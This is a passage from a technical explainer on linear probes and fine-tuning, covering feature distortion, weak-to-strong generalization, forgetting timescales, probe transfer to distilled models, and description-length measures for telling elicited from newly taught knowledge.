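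The probe does better only because pretraining produced a good representation. If pretraining had instead given *b* = (0.5, 1), the probe would need *v* = 4 to fit the training inputs and would predict 4 at (0, 1), which is off by 2. Fine-tuning would end with *v* at about 1.37 and predict that same value, which is off by about 0.63.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for inputs and representations of any size, under mild conditions on the angles between the pretrained features and the training inputs. If test inputs include directions outside those the training inputs span, and the pretrained features are good enough, fine-tuning's out-of-distribution error stays above a positive bound throughout training. The bound is higher when the output layer starts further from the correct one. As the pretrained features approach perfection, the probe's out-of-distribution error becomes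 negligible compared with fine-tuning's. In distribution, fine-tuning has the lower error if the features are at all imperfect, because unlike the probe, it can adjust them to fit the training inputs.

### Familiar and unfamiliar images

Real networks are nonlinear, so Kumar and colleagues also tested the prediction on image classifiers, most of them ResNet-50 networks. They trained on six datasets and tested on ten others that differed in some way from the training images. In Living-17, the "bear" category contained black bears and sloth bears in training, but brown bears and polar bears in the out-of-distribution test. In DomainNet, training used sketches, and the out-of-distribution test used photographs, paintings and clip art of the same kinds of object. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of training a probe first and then fine-tuning.

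| Test images | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution, average of 6 datasets | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Out of distribution, average of 10 datasets | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| DomainNet, new sketches | 84.5% | 89.4% | 91.6% |
| DomainNet, other styles | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10, new pictures | 97.3% | 91.8% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10.1, collected in nearly the same way | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
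| STL, the same categories from another source | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |

The probe beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten out-of-distribution tests. The two exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators had tried to replicate the original datasets closely. Fine-tuning still averaged 61.3% and the probe 67.1% when Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point using the out-of-distribution test itself, which nobody could do in practice. The gap therefore isn't explained by overfitting that a better stopping point could prevent.

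They also tested whether the probe's advantage depends on good pretrained features. With a network from MoCo-v2, an earlier version of the MoCo v3 method, the probe scored 82.2% on Living-17's unfamiliar animals and fine-tuning scored 77.8%. With a network from the older MoCo-v1, which is about 10% less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning scored higher, at 71% compared with 66% for the probe.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. In the linear theory, fine-tuning doesn't move the representations of inputs perpendicular to the training data. In the experiment on Living-17, representations moved an average distance of 0.0188 for familiar animals and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. This small difference is in the predicted direction. It suggests that in a deep network, most of what fine-tuning does to familiar inputs also happens to unfamiliar ones, but distances can't show whether the two sets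 of representations moved in compatible ways.

On DomainNet's sketches, fine-tuning scored below the probe even in distribution. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set, with around 20,000 examples, was too small. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compared the two methods on networks pretrained on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Fine-tuning scored below the probe in 28 of 109 conditions, and the results varied greatly between pretrained networks. EEGPT lost accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, with an average loss of 5.1 points across all 24, and in one case fell from 53.6% to 34.0%. CBraMod gained in 19 of 25, by 5.9 points on average. The study attributes the losses to feature distortion, but it tested no remedy for distortion, so ordinary overfitting of small datasets could also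 be responsible.

When a fine-tuned model scores below a probe, the information must have been available, since the probe found it. The lower score results from the training procedure, so it is not an upper bound on what the network represents.

### Probing first, then fine-tuning

Fine-tuning distorts the two-layer network because *v* starts at the wrong value, so training changes *b*₁ as well as *v* to reach a solution. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend training a linear probe first, using its weights as the initial output layer, and then fine-tuning everything. In the worked example, this starts fine-tuning at *v* = 2 and *b* = (1, 1). The error on the training inputs is already zero there, so the weights don't change and the prediction at (0, 1) stays correct.

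Other researchers had already used this two-step method as a practical trick. In the image experiments, it had the highest average score both in and out of distribution. On Living-17, it moved the representations by 0.0011 for familiar animals and 0.0009 for unfamiliar ones, less than a fifteenth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did.

The proof that the method avoids distortion applies only when the pretrained features are perfect and fine-tuning has nothing left to learn. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies the case where one feature is missing. The correct answer is the sum of *m* + 1 features, each computed by a ReLU unit, which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The pretrained network already has *m* of these features, plus a spare unit with very small random weights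 that must learn the last one.

The probe's output weights are then a poor starting point. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so even unrelated features overlap somewhat, and the probe partly compensates for the missing feature by giving the known ones too much weight. With 20 known features at right angles to one another and unlimited data, each known feature's weight is about 4% too high. Fine-tuning has to correct these weights as the spare unit learns, and it also moves the known features in the process.

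In a simulation with 20 known features, 500 input numbers and 4,000 training examples, probing first and then fine-tuning did well at the start, then got worse. To measure distortion, Boursier and Flammarion refitted the output weights on the fine-tuned network's hidden units and checked how well the refitted network reproduced the pretraining task. This amounts to running a linear probe for the old features on the new network. By this measure, probing first only delayed the distortion, which ended up about as large as with ordinary fine-tuning. All the methods except the plain probe fitted the training data almost perfectly, so the differences in their test error came from the different solutions they reached.

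Two other methods worked better than probing first in the simulation. One trains the output layer much faster than the hidden layer, so that *v* adapts before the features move much. The other penalises hidden weights for moving away from their pretrained values. But on Living-17, Kumar and colleagues found that probing first beat both a faster output layer and an explicit penalty. This is probably because a probe was already 96.5% accurate there, which left little for fine-tuning to add, whereas the simulated task depended on a feature that the pretrained network lacked.

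Boursier and Flammarion also prove that the two-speed method can learn the missing feature from a number of examples proportional to the number of input dimensions, however many features the network already has. Learning all the features from random weights would take at least about *m* times as many examples. Fine-tuning can therefore beat the from-scratch baseline on a task that depends on a feature the pretrained network didn't represent at all, because the network needs fewer examples to learn the missing feature when it already has the others.

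### Fine-tuning on a weaker model's labels

Fine-tuning can also make a representation better for a linear probe, even when many of the labels are wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They took pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, fine-tuned a small one on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and then trained a larger one on those imperfect labels. The larger model was usually more accurate than its supervisor, which they call weak-to-strong generalization.

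In one experiment, they tested how linearly the larger model represented the relevant concepts. They trained linear probes on its final activations, before and after fine-tuning, for several language tasks with two possible answers, such as judging sentiment. They give average accuracies as numbers for three of the five conditions and show the other two only as bars in a chart.

| Training | Accuracy on new examples |
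|---|---|
| Linear probe, weak labels | below 72% |
| Linear probe, correct labels | 72% |
| Full fine-tuning, weak labels | noticeably below 78% |
| Full fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe with correct labels | 78% |
| Full fine-tuning, correct labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on the weak labels raised the accuracy of a probe trained with correct labels from 72% to 78%, closing 60% of the ten-point gap between the original probe and full fine-tuning. The model's own answers after this fine-tuning were less accurate than the probe's, so its last layer contained information about the right answer that its output didn't reflect. Burns and colleagues compare this to Kirichenko and colleagues' earlier finding that fine-tuning an image classifier on data with a misleading pattern can make its answers very biased, while a probe on the same network still detects the intended concept well.

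One proposal is to fine-tune on weak labels first, to "linearize" a concept, and then elicit it with simpler methods based on linear probes. Fine-tuning on weak labels would then be useful for its effect on the representation, even if the resulting answers were poor.

### Made linear, or only made stronger?

The rise from 72% to 78% has several possible explanations. The final activations may have encoded the concept nonlinearly, and fine-tuning may have made it linear, as "linearize" implies. Or the concept may have been linear all along but varied much less than other things the vector represents.

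A faint linear concept can produce the same result because a trained probe differs from the best possible one. If fine-tuning multiplies the component along the concept's direction by ten and changes nothing else, the best linear probe is as good as before, since it can divide its weight on that component by ten. But a probe trained on limited labels, with a penalty on large weights, will find the larger component more easily. Training with weight decay did something like this in Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation. Amplification can therefore raise a measured probe score without making more information linearly available.

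More labels would help distinguish the two explanations. As the number of correct labels grows, the score of a probe on the original model should rise from 72% towards 78% if the concept was faint, but level off below 78% if it was nonlinear.

The concept may also have been linear in an earlier layer. Burns and colleagues probed only the final activations, and the last layers may specialise in the pretraining task, as in the masked autoencoders. In that case, fine-tuning might have done little more than carry the concept through to the final activations. The weak labels may also have taught the model something new, since the ones that were correct contained real information about the concept.

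*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (May 2026) gives some support to the view that fine-tuning builds on an existing linear representation. Yao, Wang and colleagues repeated weak-to-strong training on checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining. They used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, with one-billion-parameter models from the same families as supervisors. The tasks were to pick the more helpful or the less harmful of two replies.

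Students fine-tuned from the earliest checkpoints, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, never beat their supervisor. With later checkpoints, student accuracy rose above the supervisor's and then levelled off. Across the first 50 checkpoints, the accuracy of a linear probe trained on correct labels explained between 44% and 90% of the variance in student accuracy, depending on the model and task. The model's ordinary prediction loss explained between 26% and 45%, and was the better predictor in only one of the four cases, by less than a percentage point. So students learned well from weak labels mainly when the concept was linearly readable before fine-tuning.

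The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because probe accuracy and student accuracy both rise during pretraining, as do many other things. It is also unclear how much of the student was trained, since the main text describes a linear output layer on a frozen network, while the appendix refers to fine-tuning the models. If the network was frozen, the student was itself a linear probe trained on weak labels, and its accuracy would naturally track that of a probe trained on correct labels. Either way, Yao and colleagues don't compare probes before and after weak fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether the six points in the Burns experiment came from amplification or from a change of form.

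### Outputs change quickly, representations slowly

Accuracy after fine-tuning measures the model's outputs, which can change long before its representation does. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured both in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar. Each symbol in this grammar expands into a pair of symbols, so four levels of expansion turn a single symbol into a sequence of 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six alternative expansions. They pretrained the model on the full grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six.

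The share of deleted expansions in the model's output soon fell from about half to almost nothing, first at the lowest level of the grammar and last at the top. To check the representation, Luo and colleagues replaced an allowed expansion in the input with a deleted one for the same symbol and compared the model's vectors for the two versions. The vectors stayed almost identical, so the model still represented the deleted expansion as another way of writing the same symbol. It also still used deleted expansions in the input to predict what came next. Both abilities declined only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning steps.

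The two changes depend differently on the learning rate η, which suggests that they have different causes. Adam, the training algorithm they used, changes each weight by roughly η at every step. If successive steps push a weight in the same direction, it has moved about η*t* after *t* steps. If they push in random directions, most of the movement cancels and the weight has moved only about η√*t*. The number of steps needed to move a weight a distance *D* is therefore about

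*D*/η for a consistent push, and (*D*/η)² for random ones

Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates η. The time needed to suppress the deleted expansions was proportional to 1/η, and the time needed for their representation to decay was proportional to 1/η². Suppression thus seems to be a direct effect of the training signal, while the decay seems to come from accumulated noise. In a second test, they altered the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already unlikely enough. The representation decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the decay.

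A lower learning rate should then protect the representation, even if training continues until the outputs have changed just as much. Cutting the learning rate η to a tenth makes suppression take ten times as many steps, but drift a hundred times as many. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights could preserve the representation entirely, while ordinary weight decay could erase it sooner by pulling the weights away from their pretrained values.

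The same pattern appeared in a transformer pretrained on English and French text and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French well before the hundredth step, but its representations of French sentences began to deteriorate only after that. Before they deteriorated, a little French text restored its French at once. Afterwards, relearning was much slower. Luo and colleagues saw a similar separation only in some cases in two existing code-writing models, the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder.

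This drift is slower than in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, where the features start to distort almost as soon as fine-tuning begins. Kumar and colleagues attach a new output layer, whose initial errors change the features from the start, whereas Luo and colleagues keep the pretrained output layer and train on a narrower version of the same task. Fine-tuning on new grammar rules gave a more complicated pattern of forgetting and relearning. How much fine-tuning disturbs a representation therefore seems to depend on how long it lasts and how different the new task and output layer are from the old ones.

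### Old probes on new models

One way to measure how far fine-tuning has moved a representation is to train a probe on the original model and apply it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned one. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, did this with probes for harmful requests on four pretrained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model had two successors, the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the original on about 800,000 samples curated with its stronger model R1.

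The probes trained on 450 prompts that pair safe and unsafe requests containing the same alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. On the original models, the probes had an AUROC between 0.878 and 0.931 for types of prompt they hadn't trained on. The same probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models.

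The representation had nevertheless changed considerably. Tsatsos measured how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated in each successor. It had rotated 30 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. Under distillation, directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How", mostly rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

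A rotation of this size does little damage to the old probe. If both classes were round clouds of equal size, rotating the direction between them by an angle θ would leave the probe with cos θ of the original separation, which is 87% for 30 degrees. A probe with an AUROC of 0.93 would fall only to about 0.90. In the distilled models, the transferred probes kept between 88% and 98% of the separation, which was more than cos θ in all four families. Only movement along a probe's weight vector changes its score, so some of the rotation probably went in directions that don't affect the score.

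New probes trained on the successor models scored higher than the original probes had on the original models, by 0.003 to 0.026 for the distilled models and 0.016 to 0.052 for the chat models. Post-training seems to have made the distinction easier for a linear probe to read, as fine-tuning on weak labels did in Burns and colleagues' experiments, but the gains are small and uncertain.

The surviving representation may partly reflect how harmful a request sounds. On a second set of prompts from other sources, the original probes flagged 29–42% of benign requests that sounded harmful, and on the distilled models they flagged 38–68%. The probes' AUROC on this second set changed little between models, by −0.015 to +0.053. But the higher false-alarm rate shows that the scores had shifted relative to the old threshold, so reusing a probe on a fine-tuned model requires resetting the threshold.

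## How can elicited knowledge be told from newly taught knowledge?

Full fine-tuning can produce the same high score whether the model already had the relevant knowledge or learned it from the labels. Researchers call the training "elicitation" if it brings out knowledge or an ability that the network already had, and "teaching" if it supplies something the network lacked.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a test before fine-tuning can't distinguish a latent ability from an absent one if neither shows in the model's answers. They think the difference matters for safety, since someone with little data and computing power might still be able to elicit a dangerous latent ability.

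Four controls help to narrow down what a high fine-tuning score means:

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| From-scratch baseline | that the labels alone explain the score | whether pretraining supplied the variable or only useful ingredients |
| Shuffled labels | that the gain comes from answer format or a faulty test | whether the network had the real pattern before training |
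| Score by number of labels | that the labels taught more than they could contain | whether they taught a short rule |
| Score by number of trainable parameters | that the update stores more than it can hold | whether it stores a short rule |

### Starting from random weights

The from-scratch baseline trains the same architecture on the same labels, starting from random weights. It should score about 50% on statements about new cities, because the labels don't give those cities' locations. A pretrained model that scores 95% after fine-tuning must therefore have learned the locations in pretraining. But if the labels mark whether a statement contains the word "not", the from-scratch network will soon reach 100% too, so the fine-tuning score can't show what the model learned in pretraining.

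Most variables are somewhere in between. A small gap above the baseline doesn't show that the pretrained network lacked the variable, since a large labelled set may teach what pretraining had already supplied. This may explain why the masked autoencoder finished only 2.4 points above its from-scratch score. A large gap shows that pretraining helped, but perhaps only by supplying ingredients for learning the variable, as in Boursier and Flammarion's result on learning a missing feature. For example, a model that has learned English will pick up almost any property of English sentences faster than a network with random weights, whether or not it already represented that property.

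### Shuffling the labels

As a control, the researcher shuffles the training labels among the statements and fine-tunes again. Accuracy on new statements should then be about 50%. A clearly higher score suggests a fault in the experiment, such as the true labels reaching the model by another route.

Shuffling the labels preserves the set of possible answers and how common each one is, so the model can still learn the answer format. Suppose a model is right only 30% of the time before fine-tuning because it often writes something other than "true" or "false". If training on shuffled labels raises its accuracy to 50%, 20 points of any improvement with the real labels could come from learning the format.

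Shuffled labels cannot separate elicitation from teaching, and neither can the fixed random labels in Hewitt and Liang's control task, because elicitation and teaching both require labels that follow a real pattern.

### Counting labels

A balanced true-or-false label carries one bit, so ten labels carry at most ten bits. If a model labels hundreds of new statements correctly after training on ten, it can't have learned those facts one by one from the labels. It could still have learned a short rule from them, such as answering "false" whenever the sentence contains "not". Fast learning therefore shows that the model only needed to learn something simple, given what it already had.

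*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct after fine-tuning each on the same 29 worked solutions, written by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Fine-tuning recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter model. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse, although their validation loss improved. Because all three models trained on the same solutions, the solutions alone can't explain the large model's gain.

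Still, 29 examples may contain a lot of information, because a worked solution can run to thousands of tokens, and each token can carry some bits that the model didn't have. Comparing a worked solution with a true-or-false label requires counting bits instead of examples.

Needing many labels doesn't prove that fine-tuning taught the model something new either, because elicitation can fail. *Rethinking Speech Foundation Model Fine-tuning* (2026) treats fine-tuning as a way to activate knowledge that a pretrained speech model contains. With the same pretrained model and settings, some random seeds gave full performance and others fell short. A researcher who ran only one of the bad seeds might conclude that the model lacked the knowledge.

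### Counting trainable parameters

One can also limit the size of the update, and so how much new knowledge it can add. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 100 trained parameters would hold about 200 bits. The estimate comes from whole models trained on facts such as the capital of the USA, so it is only a rough guide to what a few fine-tuned parameters can hold. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits.

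*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained small numbers of randomly chosen parameters and measured how much of the benefit of full fine-tuning they recovered. For *P* trained parameters, the share of the gap recovered is

*r*(*P*) = (score with *P* trained − score before training) / (score after full fine-tuning − score before training)

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between the model's score before training and its score after full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If those two scores were 60% and 90%, the model would score up to 75% in the first case and 88.5% in the second.

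A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fits the relationship between the number of parameters and the share recovered. With *P* on a logarithmic scale, such a curve has the form

*r*(*P*) = 1 / (1 + (*P*₅₀/*P*)ᵏ)

where *P*₅₀ is the number of parameters that recovers half the gap and *k* sets the steepness. For illustration, a curve that passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000 has a *k* of about 0.64. It gives 19% at 10 parameters and 81% at 1,000. Each tenfold increase in *P* multiplies the ratio of recovered to unrecovered gap by about 4.4. The curve is smooth, so it offers no natural point at which elicitation ends and teaching begins.

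The study presents its counts as upper bounds on the smallest number of parameters that would do. A better training method might need fewer, and Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, found one that does for mathematics problems. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces a weight matrix *W* with

*W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ

The matrices *U*, Σ and *V* come from a standard decomposition of *W*, and each *P*ᵢ is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers *v*ᵢ, which many layers can share. Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate written solutions, and reinforcement learning rewarded the model's own solutions when the final answer was correct.

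| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen 16-bit parameters contain 208 bits, far too few to teach a model arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. Some of the gain may come merely from a change of format. They also cite another group's evaluation, in which the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, and in that comparison 13 parameters raised the score only to 91.8%. Format probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because the average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% after full fine-tuning.

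The difference between the two training methods complicates using a parameter count to measure prior knowledge. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model has to learn under each method. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most 1 bit, all of it relevant to the task. A written solution also contains incidental choices of wording, which supervised training teaches the model to reproduce. The number of parameters needed therefore depends on the training method as well as on the model.

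The number of trained parameters needed also depends on the model family and the task. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models for the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) trained a small vision transformer by moving its weights along a limited number of random directions. The network needed more directions to sort pictures into the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 than into the ten of CIFAR-10, although its size hardly changed. Needing few trained parameters is therefore much better evidence of prior knowledge if the same limited training fails from random weights.

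A low-rank adapter can still store a lot of information. Ward, Riechers and Shai trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct and recovered 73–90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on reasoning tests. A rank-1 adapter on a model this large can have around ten million parameters. At 2 bits each, they could store around 20 million bits, so the adapter's size doesn't rule out that training taught the model new knowledge.

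### Measuring a probe by its description length

The number of labels and the shape of the learning curve can be combined into one quantity, measured in bits. Voita and Titov (2020) did this for probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine that Alice has a set of representations with their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible.

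Alice sends Bob a small first block of labels uncompressed. Both then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses her probe's predictions to compress the next block. The number of bits needed for each label equals the probe's cross-entropy loss on it. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat until Bob has every label. The total number of bits, called the online codelength, is small if the probe learns to predict well from little data.

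Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison of real part-of-speech tags with random ones, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on ELMo. They also compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the word vectors had random weights, using a different dataset and a smaller probe.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Online codelength (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors: real tags / random tags | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
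| First layer: real tags / random tags | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Parts of speech: trained / random weights | 97.8% / 95.7% | 192 / 294 |
| Types of phrase: trained / random weights | 86.4% / 77.6% | 570 / 1,081 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate for random tags than for real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to send because the probe needed a great many examples to memorise them. Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. When ELMo's two upper layers were ranked by accuracy, their order depended on the random seed.

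Part of the codelength comes from labels that even the fully trained probe predicts poorly. Voita and Titov therefore subtract the final probe's cross-entropy on the data and interpret the remainder as the model's part of the codelength, meaning the extra bits Alice sends because Bob doesn't have the trained probe yet.

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) introduced a related measure, surplus description length, which counts the bits a learner uses above a chosen target loss. Ordinary codelength describes learning from a dataset of a given size, whereas this measure describes how many extra bits it takes to reach a predictor of a given quality. If the target is the lowest loss that any model in the class could reach, researchers usually don't know its value and so can't subtract it.

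### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues apply the same idea to fine-tuning and subtract the loss that the model actually reaches. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on label *i* just before the model first trains on it, *n* the number of labels and *L* the final model's average loss on held-out data. The excess description length is

EDL = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ − *nL*

Alice and Bob now start with copies of the same pretrained network. The sum is the number of bits Alice needs to send all the labels during the first pass through the data. Later passes require no more bits, because Bob already has the labels and can repeat the training himself. The product *nL* is the number of bits she would need to send *n* new labels using the final model. The difference is the number of bits of generalizable information that the network has absorbed from the labels during training.

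Two hypothetical networks train on the same 1,000 balanced true-or-false labels. Both start with a loss of 1 bit and finish with a held-out loss of 0.1 bits.

| How the loss falls during the first pass | Sum of losses | *nL* | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 0.1 after five labels | 5 × 1 + 995 × 0.1 = 104.5 bits | 100 bits | 4.5 bits |
| In a straight line over all 1,000 labels | 1,000 × 0.55 = about 550 bits | 100 bits | about 450 bits |

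The final score doesn't distinguish the two networks, but their EDLs differ a hundredfold. With 4.5 bits, one can pick one of about 23 equally likely rules. That would be enough if the network already had a couple of dozen ways of responding to a statement and the labels only had to indicate which one to use. This is how Donoway and colleagues explain why a handful of examples can elicit an ability.

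A single binary label can carry more than 1 bit if it is surprising. If seven of eight equally likely rules predict "true" and the label is "false", the label carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits and leaves only one rule. Such labels are necessarily rare, so the average information per label is at most 1 bit.

### More labels, more or less information per label

Donoway and colleagues also expect EDL per label to fall under elicitation as the training set grows, because the first few labels supply almost all the information. Under teaching, they expect it to rise at first.

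They illustrate the rise with a task made up of *K* separate facts. The model learns a fact by seeing one example of it, after which every label that depends on this fact costs Δ bits less. With examples drawn at random, the expected EDL per label is

(*K*Δ/*n*)[1 − (1 + *n*/*K*)e^(−*n*/*K*)]

For 100 facts worth 1 bit each, this comes to 0.05 bits per label with 10 labels, 0.30 with 179 and 0.10 with 1,000. EDL per label peaks when *n* is about 1.79*K*. With only 10 labels, the final model lacks most of the facts, so its held-out loss is high and little of what it has seen helps with new inputs. Beyond the peak, most labels repeat facts the model has already learned.

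The contrast is not sharp, because the curve for the quick learner in the worked example also rises before it falls. With four labels, the learner's loss is still 1 bit at the end, so its EDL is zero. EDL per label is 0.9 bits with five labels and 0.0045 bits with 1,000. An experiment whose smallest training set has 50 labels would show only the fall. So a falling curve shows only that any early rise was over before the smallest training set the researcher tried.

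### How EDL can mislead

With random labels, EDL should be about zero. If the labels are balanced and unrelated to the inputs, each takes about 1 bit to encode during the first pass, and new ones would take the same, however well the model memorises the training set. A clearly positive EDL therefore means that the labels contained something learnable. With shuffled labels, this can only be something that shuffling preserves, such as the answer format or the frequency of each answer.

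EDL can also be negative if training makes the model worse on new inputs. Suppose the model memorises 1,000 random labels. For each new statement, it then gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and is wrong half the time. Its held-out loss is about 1.74 bits, and EDL is about −740 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is non-negative on average only if training never raises the expected loss on new data, which in practice requires stopping before the model overfits.

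Teaching can also be mistaken for elicitation when the new knowledge applies to few inputs. If a rule lowers the loss by Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs, learning it lowers the average loss by πΔ. Suppose 1% of the statements concern a subject new to the model, and the labels teach it a rule that lowers the loss by 1 bit on each of them. Over 1,000 labels, the rule can add at most about 10 bits to EDL, even though the knowledge is new. Measuring EDL on those statements separately would avoid this problem.

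Conversely, learning the answer format can make elicitation look like teaching. If the model has to write "The answer is true" instead of "true", the extra words add bits to the loss until it has learned to produce them. At 20 bits per answer for the first three answers, they would add 60 bits to EDL, far more than the 4.5 bits in the elicitation case. They can also distort the curve of EDL per label, which may fall as the model learns the format and then rise as it learns the task. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting the loss only on the words that give the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

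### Experiments with real models

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) applied EDL to several families of language models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits in a single example brought out a large share of a model's best performance.

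To check that EDL responds to prior knowledge, one has to know what the model knew beforehand, and the surest way is to teach it that knowledge first. Donoway and colleagues taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measured EDL on a related task. This preparation changed the task's pattern from that expected of teaching to that of elicitation, and reduced the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between existing models, which differ in many other ways. When the researchers shuffled the labels instead, EDL fell to nearly zero.

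The researchers also looked at EDL per trainable parameter to find out when methods such as LoRA run out of capacity. These methods fell behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation, but only above 1 bit per parameter for teaching. The researchers don't yet have a theory that explains these thresholds.

If the thresholds applied to the two networks in the worked example, eliciting 4.5 bits would take between 45 and 450 parameters, while teaching 450 bits would take 450 or fewer. The two cases could then need similar numbers of parameters despite the hundredfold difference in bits, so EDL would separate them much better than a parameter count.

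### The same network, a different number

EDL describes a training run, so it depends on the training procedure. Researchers usually train in batches, and every label in a batch counts at the loss before the update. In batches of 32, a network that learns the task from its first batch has an EDL of 32 × 0.9 = 28.8 bits. With a very low learning rate, the loss might stay near 1 throughout the first pass and reach 0.1 only after many more passes. EDL would then be about 900 bits, twice the figure for the slow learner, even if the network already represented truth well before training.

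Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence legitimate, since some procedures extract information more efficiently than others, and they advise keeping the procedure fixed in any comparison. That works for comparing two models if the same settings suit both. For a single model, a low EDL is more informative than a high one, because it shows that a few bits were enough, while a high EDL may only mean that the training was inefficient.

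### Where does elicitation end?

Even a perfect measure of information would not show where elicitation ends and teaching begins. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) avoid depending on any one training procedure by considering all possible programs. They define the complexity of a task, given a model's weights, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to those weights. The program may contain training examples, an adapter or a prompt, so its length measures labels and parameters on the same scale. The model's information about the task is the complexity without the model minus the complexity with it, which is like a comparison with a from-scratch baseline, measured in bits.

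Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper bound on its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and instruction following, and found that 151 kilobytes could be enough to adapt them to strong performance on some of these tasks. They also compared the same model at different stages of training. Strong performance first became possible after pretraining, but reaching a pretrained model's best performance typically required programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After the developers post-trained the model, far shorter programs achieved the same performance.

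Whether a one-gigabyte program "elicits" what the pretrained model already had is largely a matter of definition. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide what program length and score would count as superficial, so they report the whole trade-off between the two. Critics of the view that post-training only brings out existing knowledge point out that many tasks keep improving with much more training. Both sides can be right if most of the information comes from pretraining but a substantial part comes from post-training.

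Elicitation is also hard to tell from teaching when a network has all the parts of an ability but has never combined them. Donoway and colleagues count it as elicitation when a model already knows the parts of a task and gets better at using them. This is a sensible choice for predicting how easily a model could acquire a dangerous skill, because combining the parts may take very few labels.

It is less suitable for judging what the network represented. In the squared unit discussed earlier, a tiny change to one weight makes the product *h*₁*h*₂ readable. A few labels and a single trained parameter are enough, shuffled labels would not produce the same result, and EDL would be a few bits. Every control suggests elicitation, yet the network had never computed the product. Finding that out requires examining the activations from before fine-tuning. If the variable is a stored fact rather than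 a combination of inputs, testing on individuals left out of training is a further check.

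## Can a network store information that neither method extracts?

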